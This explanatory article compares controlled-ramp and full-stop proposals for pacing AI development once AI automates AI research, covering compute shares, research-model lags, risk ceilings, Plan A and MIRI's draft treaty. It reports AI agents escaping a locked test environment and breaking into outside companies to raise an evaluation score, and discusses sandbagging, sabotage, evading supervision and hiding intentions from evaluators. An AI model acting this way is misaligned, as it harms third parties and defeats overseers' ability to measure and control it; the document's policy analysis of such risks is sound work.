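# Controlled ramp or full stop: how to restrain AI capability once AI does AI research

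## What is the choice between a controlled ramp and a full stop?

A controlled ramp and a full stop are two ways to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) once AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Under a controlled ramp, developers may make their best system more capable only in steps, at a limited pace, and must evaluate each step before taking the next. Under a full stop, they may not make it more capable at all until stated conditions are met, though people may keep using existing models. Both rules apply to the capability frontier, which is the ability of the most capable AI system in existence, even if a company uses that system only internally.

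Both proposals concern automated AI research, in which AI systems would do most of the work of designing, coding and running the experiments behind new models. Supporters of restraint fear that this could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in capability as AI systems improve their successors. They disagree about whether to slow or halt that process.

### The feedback loop

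A developer trains a model on many chips and gives copies of it to its researchers. The copies write and debug code, set up experiments, read the results and, as they get better, suggest what to try next. Some of the experiments find improvements, such as cleaner training data or a method that produces a more capable model with the same number of chips. The developer uses these improvements in its next model, which is a better research assistant, so the next batch of improvements arrives sooner. Many people in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, though some keep that term for a system that builds its successor with no human help.

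Such a loop does not necessarily keep accelerating. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation of models takes twelve months and each model cuts the time to its successor by 30%. The next generations then take 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, and infinitely many generations, including the first, would take 40 months in total. But if advances get harder to find at a rate that exactly cancels each new model's speedup, the interval stays at twelve months. Experiments also need chips and time, no matter how fast an AI can write the code for them.

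The most detailed outside measurement of the loop so far comes from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems and their risks. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

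The direction of that finding is more certain than its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

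In informal polls, Anthropic's own employees estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, defines two milestones that help to place these figures. An Automated Coder is an AI that fully automates software engineering. A top-expert-dominating AI, a much higher milestone, outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Unlike a top-expert-dominating AI, an Automated Coder might still rely on people to judge which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research still advances mainly through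 AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### Three uses for the same chips

A developer has a limited amount of computing power, or compute, to divide among three activities. Capability research consists of the experiments and training runs that produce stronger models. Safety research consists of understanding, testing and controlling models, and AI systems increasingly do that work too. The rest of the compute goes to serving customers, which brings in the money for all three.

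The competition is visible from outside. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its capacity. A few weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

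A limit on capability research therefore frees chips under either a ramp or a stop, but it doesn't require developers to use them for safety research. A developer could instead use them to sign up more customers, and a company with investors to satisfy has a strong reason to do so. So it matters a lot whether a plan specifies where the spare compute must go.

### Two ends of a range

In practice, there is no sharp line between a ramp and a stop. A ramp's designer has to choose how large each step may be, how long to wait between steps and whose approval the developer needs. A ramp with waits of a few days is hardly a restraint, and one with waits of several years is close to a stop. A stop's designer has to choose the conditions that end it, which can be so easy to meet that the stop is only a short delay or so hard that it becomes a ban.

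Most detailed plans combine a controlled ramp with a full stop. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan A, AI capability rises slowly and then holds for a long time near the level of top human experts. The alternative, Plan S, starts with a halt of several years, followed by slow scaling. Much of the difference between the plans is whether the delay comes before or after AI systems become much more capable.

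Keeping new capabilities from the public might reduce misuse, but it is neither a ramp nor a stop, because the capability frontier could keep rising inside the companies, where the research loop runs. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, raised this possibility when the idea of slowing down gained support in September 2026. He said companies could withhold new capabilities but research was unlikely to slow, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

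We can compare plans along this range on three criteria. The first is how much useful AI labour a plan preserves, meaning the work that AI systems do, above all in safety research. The amount of labour depends on how many systems there are, how fast they run and how good they are. The second is the safety margin, which covers how far the systems in use stay below the level at which a failure would be catastrophic, and how much time people have to notice and correct problems. The third is verifiability, or whether a rival company or a foreign government can check that a developer is following the rule.

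These tests conflict. A stronger model may do better safety research, but it also leaves less margin if it misbehaves. Neither of the other two tests matters without verifiability, because a developer that cannot see what its rivals are doing has little reason to hold back. In an essay of November 30, 2026, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

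### From "pause" to "pace"

The public argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Existing models would have stayed in use.

Other proposals made the halt conditional. A developer continues until a model reaches a specified danger level, and goes further only once the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, links safeguards to capability thresholds like this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz backed a mandatory version in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), with stronger testing and safety requirements and a halt to frontier training at any laboratory that failed them until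 it could pass. A conditional pause therefore works as a ramp unless the developer fails the requirements, when it becomes a stop.

The question became urgent for AI companies in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. According to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he also said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

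On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly described the request as being for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), instead reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development, which is a much stronger demand.

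The request was narrow enough that people with quite different views could sign. Among the comments thezvi collected, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague signed but said he did not favour stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought it "softpedaling". He argued that better security and oversight would be of little use once self-improvement had really begun, so presenting them as reasons to seek more time made the problem look more manageable than it is. The number of signatures is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but it gives little support to any particular way of using that option.

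On September 3, New York state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes and three legislators from Illinois and California went a step further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wanted the laboratories to negotiate the framework jointly, let third parties verify it independently, and keep cooperating until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. They left the permitted pace to the companies.

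Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. By pacing, he meant that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

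His plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps did not have to happen strictly in that order.

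Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models, and nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Current models can do both, and he argued that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a serious argument for delaying now rather than earlier, but it does not settle the choice between a ramp and a stop, because researchers could study today's models under either.

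Altman and Musk backed the call. Donald Trump rejected it, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to a full stop. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

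By the end of November both leading companies had proposed more specific versions of a ramp, and neither had proposed a stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for a law, including a speed limit on self-improvement. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. According to Diario TI, in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that Amodei's version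 would leave decisions to the law, while OpenAI's would leave them to an agreement among laboratories.

Critics doubted that such a ramp would restrain much. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said the waiting periods were too short and nothing in Amodei's proposals would keep progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. The arithmetic partly supports him. A 14-day wait adds little to a development cycle of many months, though it would matter more if the cycle shrank to a few weeks.

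Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi's reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the first reason applies only to a pause that some parties ignore, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer matters because someone who rejects a stop only because rivals would cheat should support one if inspectors could reliably catch them, whereas someone who expects careful developers to succeed would prefer the ramp even then.

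## How would a controlled ramp work?

A controlled ramp is a repeated cycle. A regulator, or a group of developers acting under an agreement, permits a set increase in capability. A developer trains a model up to that limit, evaluators test it, and someone with the power to refuse decides whether anyone may use it. The regulator or group then permits another increase or keeps the limit unchanged.

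### One turn of the cycle

Before permitting an increase, a regulator needs a way to measure capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the employees' statement of July 2026, suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The paper recommends including some private benchmarks, since companies can prepare their models for public ones. A single score is convenient for a rule, but two models with the same score can differ a lot in how well they do AI research or break into computers, so the measure might have to focus on those risky abilities.

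Training is the least predictable part. Developers choose the chips, data and methods, but they learn how capable the resulting model is only by testing it. They can test intermediate versions during a long run and stop when one reaches the limit, but a new method may still produce a bigger jump in capability than expected. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need an explicit plan for that case. The simplest plan would be to store the model securely and not use it, though this would take discipline from a company that had just spent a lot of money training it.

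Evaluators have to test a model before the company's own researchers start using it, because internal use drives the feedback loop. They look for dangerous abilities and for signs that the model would sabotage research or evade supervision. They also have to watch the developer, because a company that wants to stay under the limit could train its model to do badly on tests of AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for evidence of it.

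Whether a developer may proceed depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require a single project building artificial general intelligence to present a safety case at formal checkpoints. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Under that rule, the developer must wait if tests are inconclusive, whereas it could go ahead if evaluators had to prove danger. The paper would also let technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause.

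Sometimes developers should go back a step. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he expected that developers would need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different architecture. A ramp with fixed dates and no time to repeat steps would pressure evaluators to approve whatever model was ready.

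### Four options, from crude to precise

*How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways for the US government to control the pace. The AI Futures Project wrote it in about a week and calls the proposals tentative. It lists them in this order:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies may not improve their frontier models, including internal ones.
2. **Minimum compute shares.** Companies must spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
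3. **A lag on research models.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. **A risk ceiling.** Companies must keep the probability of catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The order runs from easiest to hardest to carry out. A government could impose the pause with almost no preparation because the rule is simple. Companies must use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves none for training. The project sees this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away. It would then adopt either the compute shares or the lag, but not both. It considers the risk ceiling the best regime if the government runs it well, but puts it last because competent assessors and reliable methods do not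 exist yet.

A controlled ramp may well begin with a short stop. Even that stop would not prevent all progress, since companies could generate training data and store it for later, and their human engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting sooner would clearly help, while others expect it to make little difference or help slightly. One danger of waiting is that companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached this one. All of the members favour moderate trials now, especially a requirement to use 5% to 20% of compute for safety research, so that officials and auditors gain experience.

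A ramp in one country cannot last long if others don't join it. The project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States in capability, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. It estimates that domestic rules could provide a delay of about a year at most. An international agreement could extend the delay to years or even decades. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States should now regulate at home, then invite China to match it.

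### What each rule limits, and how it fails

**Compute shares** limit the fraction of a company's compute that can go to capability research. If 70% is reserved for customers and 25% for safety research, 5% remains for making models more capable. A company with a million chips could then use 50,000 for capability research. If its fleet grew to four million, it could use 200,000 at the same percentage. The regulator would therefore have to keep measuring capability and adjust the shares, as the AI Futures Project recommends.

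The customer share also leaves a loophole. A developer could have a friendly outside firm use the model to produce training data, count this as customer service and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The project would prohibit both, and would place auditors inside the company with access similar to a privileged employee's.

The safety share is trickier, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful. The project doubts that a regulator could separate the two, since the company knows far more about the work. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with their safety compute. A company that sneaked capability research into this share would pay for it alone but have to share the results with all its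 competitors.

This is clever, but publication also hinders safety research. Companies won't want to run safety experiments on their newest production code if they must then reveal it, and experiments on older or simplified systems may be less informative about the models that matter. The project would exempt some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research. Even for the full 25%, the project's own modelling assumes that safety research speeds up capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which in effect doubles the amount going to capability research.

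**A lag on research models** weakens the feedback loop directly, without limiting compute. A nine-month lag would be three times the longest wait that Amodei proposed in November, and like his, it would matter most when progress is fastest. If a new model takes three months to build, the researchers' AI assistants would be three generations behind the frontier. People who doubt that AI will ever accelerate its own development would therefore lose little by accepting the rule. The lag also delays when an AI becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. Customers would probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give the rest of society time to respond.

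Even a long lag doesn't directly limit how capable the next model may be. If human researchers using older assistants find a much better training method, frontier capability can still jump. The rule also needs to define when training ends, or a company could train an old model so much further that it was effectively a new one. Auditors would also have to judge which uses count as assisting AI research. An exception for safety work would be useful, but it would again require distinguishing safety research from capability research.

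**A risk ceiling** would directly limit the risk of catastrophe, which is what people worry about. Several outside assessors would each estimate the probability that a company's operations over a coming period lead to catastrophe, and the regulator would take a weighted average. A company could then lower its estimated risk in ways that other rules don't reward, such as choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much compute or spending more on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If it caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model, it would have to withdraw that model, because slowing down alone would leave the danger in place.

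The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its proposed ceiling of 1% per month is far higher than the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% figure comes from an example with three companies at the frontier, in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover and the United States can lower that risk only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

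Risk also adds up over time under a monthly ceiling. If each of three companies runs an independent 1% risk every month, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months and 84% after five years. To keep the total at 40% over five years, each company's monthly risk would have to average below 0.3%. A longer ramp therefore needs a stricter monthly ceiling, or a limit on total risk as well, because otherwise the extra time could make things worse.

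More immediately, nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, a government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove in either case. Compute records are much harder to dispute. A short assessment period also gives companies little reason to pay for safety research that would help only years later. The project therefore warns that a badly run risk ceiling could be worse than a cruder rule, because it might take that rule's place.

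**Limits on research compute** can be simpler than separate shares for customers and safety. Kokotajlo's list for policymakers, as summarised by 80,000 Hours, includes a rule that 80% of compute must serve customers and 20% may go to research and development. The company would still decide how to divide its research compute between safety and capability, and competition would push it towards capability. A percentage also lets research compute grow with the company. A regulator could prevent this with an absolute limit, in chips or computing operations, but researchers would still find ways to get more from the same chips, and may find them quickly if AI systems do the research.

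**A tax on deployment** would charge companies for the computing they use to serve customers. It might slow the spread of AI through the economy, and a government could use the money for public safety research. But it would be a poor way to pace the frontier, because it makes internal research relatively cheaper and so gives a company with spare chips more reason to use them on the next model. The tax would also slow development somewhat by reducing the revenue that pays for that model, but a well-funded company could borrow to cover the loss. A tax on research compute would suit the purpose better, although the richest developers could simply pay it.

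### How large should a step be?

The benefit of a ramp depends on which part of the process gets the extra time. In its example, the AI Futures Project assumes that going from an Automated Coder to a top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed. If a regulator divided this range into 20 equal steps of capability and permitted one step every three months, the same progress would take five years.

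On average, that is a little over three times slower than full speed, but a self-reinforcing process speeds up as it goes. Suppose, for illustration, that at full speed the lower half of the range takes 15 months and the upper half takes three months. (This sketch is simpler than the AI Futures Project's formal takeoff model.) If the pace also increases smoothly, each step takes about 15% less time than the one before it. The first step takes about 12 weeks and the last takes four days.

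The table compares this path with two ways of stretching it to five years. In one, a rule slows every part of the climb by the same factor. In the other, the regulator permits equal steps at equal intervals.

| | Full speed | Same slowdown throughout | 20 equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the range | 15 months | 50 months | 30 months |
| Upper half of the range | 3 months | 10 months | 30 months |
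| First step | 12 weeks | 40 weeks | 3 months |
| Last step | 4 days | 13 days | 3 months |
| Whole climb | 18 months | 60 months | 60 months |

Both ramps last five years, but they divide the time differently. The uniform slowdown spends most of it on weaker models and still leaves less than two weeks for the final step. The equal steps hardly slow the beginning and make the upper half ten times slower. The AI Futures Project raises the same objection to its own compute shares. A constant percentage gains most of its time at fairly low capability levels, but time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more useful safety research. It expects the lag on research models to allow faster progress than compute shares at low levels and slower progress at high ones.

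In the full-speed column of this example, researchers would have three months to deal with the entire upper half of the range, which is also a reason to doubt that developers could proceed without restraint and fix problems as they appear. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, even with help from expert-level AI. Some failures could stay hidden, because a capable and misaligned model might behave well until it no longer had to.

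Small steps work only if developers can stop at them. Near the top, full-speed research would cover four steps in three weeks, so a developer that discovered an overshoot three weeks late could be a year ahead of schedule. Equal steps on a benchmark index may also not be equally dangerous. A model might become able to hide its intentions from its evaluators at one of them, and a sensible regulator would want to wait longer there but may not be able to tell in advance which step it is.

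### Plan A's schedule

Plan A in *AI 2040* is a slow climb in AI capability followed by a long hold. It starts with a temporary shutdown, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario noted. By 2030 the United States and China have the monitoring infrastructure to begin the climb. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes what follows. Existing companies keep training models, but only in data centres that both countries can inspect. The two governments raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. After about five years, in the mid-2030s, AI systems match top human experts and the ceiling stops rising.

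The hold lasts about five more years in the scenario. Its level is a compromise: the models can do a great deal of alignment research, but the planners think people could still contain them in guarded data centres, with other AI systems watching them, even if some turned out to be hostile. They don't think this would work for superintelligence. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that their systems are aligned, governments give the systems certain powers and let capabilities rise again. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the plan allows the hold to continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours.

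During a hold on capability, chip production continues and the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. After five years, there are 32 times as many workers if the number doubles annually, and about a thousand times as many if it doubles twice a year. Countries limit this growth with tradable compute permits, but people must still supervise far more systems, so the safety margin may shrink even though no single system becomes more capable.

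Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to stretch the ramp beyond a decade or two. The agreement could collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A country could hide perhaps 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous system in secret, which the planners estimate would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving until much smaller facilities can train dangerous models. And a world without more advanced AI has other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The first three are reasons to doubt that the restraint would hold, so they would be weaker if governments could also stop hardware and algorithms from improving.

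### Slow the chips or slow the ideas?

Models improve because developers use more compute and find better algorithms, which here include better training methods and data. A common simplification is to multiply the two to get effective compute, *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute used in a training run and *A* is how efficiently the algorithms use it. A regulator can permit a hundredfold increase in effective compute by letting *C* rise a hundredfold while *A* stays almost constant, or the other way round.

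Plan A mostly lets compute grow and tries to suppress algorithmic progress, because compute is easier to take away than an algorithm the world already knows, even though chips are also easier to count than ideas. Under Plan A, each side has the means to disable the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. That would remove much of the gain in *C*, but any gain in *A* would remain.

The choice also matters for secret projects. In replies to comments on its announcement, the AI Futures Project described a scenario in which a covert Chinese project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The hidden project would get the full benefit of a permitted increase that came from a published algorithm, but none of the benefit if the increase came from more chips. One of the planners gave this as a main reason to scale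 through compute.

Plan A would suppress algorithmic progress partly by making companies publish their AI research. A company has less reason to fund a discovery that every competitor can copy at once. Some progress would continue, and the planners accept this because they doubt that anyone could solve alignment without improving algorithms along the way.

Several commenters found this the weakest part of the plan. One pointed out that a company can profit from being first even if it must publish, and another replied that a member of the project had conceded on a podcast that the plan would have to rely mainly on regulation rather than transparency. Others thought free publication might spread a dangerous breakthrough. One of them proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and making it a serious crime to share it with anyone else. The project replied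 that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases, but it was open to stricter limits if there were political will and a way to reduce the drawbacks.

The most concrete objection was that ordinary bureaucracy would react too slowly. A commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI "smoother" to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but the benchmarks don't show it. An American agency with 200 staff, busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre harming fish, takes months to respond. By then, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique, and only presidents and prime ministers could reverse it. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and trusted governments much more to control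 chips, chip factories and the machines that make advanced chips. The estimate is a guess, but the story shows a real problem. An important idea is harder for a regulator to spot than a new data centre, which is visible from the air, and the regulator may not recognise it until everyone is using it.

A variant called Plan A* keeps many of Plan A's measures but restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithmic research continue. A commenter who had worked on the scenario proposed it, arguing that a shortage of compute would slow the research too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. He thought restricting compute might gain 15 to 30 years on its own in many possible worlds, though he gave no calculation. Another participant ranked the variant among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

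*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the mechanism. It models the growth of AI time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so a compute slowdown slows capability in two ways. Developers have fewer chips for training, and they find fewer algorithmic improvements. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with the model.

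But the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Plan A* would be most likely to fail in that case. Automated researchers could run the same experiments with less compute or choose better ones, so progress might depend less on compute than it did when people did the research. The evidence from 2019 to 2025 cannot show whether this would happen, because AI systems did little of the research for most of those years.

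Plan A* would also leave fewer chips to run AI workers, so it would produce less AI labour for safety research at any given level of capability. But it would avoid the huge stock of hardware that Plan A has to be ready to destroy. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If that is roughly right and remains so once AI does the research, restricting chips is probably the safer approach, since governments can see chips and would not have to judge every new idea. If much of the progress can happen on modest hardware, Plan A* would steadily reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system, including for people outside the agreement.

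## What would a full stop halt, and what would it leave running?

A full stop needs a line that capability may not cross. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several places to draw it. Governments could freeze each company at its current level, or let slower companies catch up with the leader. They could name a dangerous capability and prohibit progress beyond it. They could also cap the number of chips that one organisation holds, or the amount of computing in one training run. Freezing each company at its current level would require someone to measure every company's best model, and would reward whoever was ahead that day. A cap on computing would avoid measuring models, but it limits capability only indirectly.

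### The agreement MIRI drafted

The most detailed stop proposal relies on computing caps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft therefore counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform during training:

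- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody may train a new model.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP**, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- **From 10²² FLOP up to those ceilings**, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, a developer needs no permission.

A training run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft allows groups of chips up to this size outside monitored sites, so a small company could train modest models freely but could not secretly build a large one.

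The training compute ceiling for new models is below what developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. The MIRI team wanted a margin because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. It counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the ceiling in mid-2025 and would let people keep using them, because developers have already published many of them and cannot take them back. Under this stop, the most capable models would be old ones unless training methods improved.

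The caps would not hold for long on their own, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without asking permission. A single discovery could also cut the computing needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

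The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that nobody may fund, host, teach or publish. The MIRI team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on computing alone would let capability rise through better algorithms.

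Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, could continue as long as it did not advance general capability. That boundary would be hard to police, because a company that trains a model to plan chemistry experiments might find a method that improves planning in general. The technical body could also exempt training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, if it supervised them.

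People could keep using services like ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips. The number of AI workers could therefore grow for years while their quality stayed about the same. But operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, so if inspection methods were poor, the world would lose a lot of useful AI labour at the start.

### When the MIRI stop would end

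The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it but leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a globally monitored project to resume development cautiously. They might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrations of power first. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. Either the United States or China could veto a lasting change to the caps.

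The alignment condition is hard to apply because the team expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, while researchers would build their record on models no stronger than today's. A government that applied the condition strictly might never lift the stop, and one that applied it loosely would have to trust that methods proven on weak systems also work on strong ones.

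The draft also depends on a judgement that has quickly become dated. It says the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025. As of August 2025, according to the draft, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. It warned that this would change once a model could automate much of AI research. METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic suggests that the change is under way, although the size of the speedup is uncertain. A stop that began now would need rules about using existing models for research, and those would be much harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs.

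### Plan S and the Compute Pause Button

In Plan S, the alternative to Plan A in *AI 2040*, the stop is a first stage. In the version its planners prefer, governments halt capability gains for at least three to five years. Developers then resume scaling slowly, to the level of top human experts and eventually to superintelligence, taking much longer than under Plan A. MIRI's draft instead makes the length of the halt depend on conditions.

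One of the planners, who prefers Plan A, thinks that even a secure agreement should permit superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years, because a long delay would still carry other dangers, such as nuclear war. He grants that the opening halt of Plan S is simpler than a ramp and so harder to get wrong. But that simplicity ends when scaling resumes, because governments then need the evaluators and safety cases that a ramp needs from the beginning.

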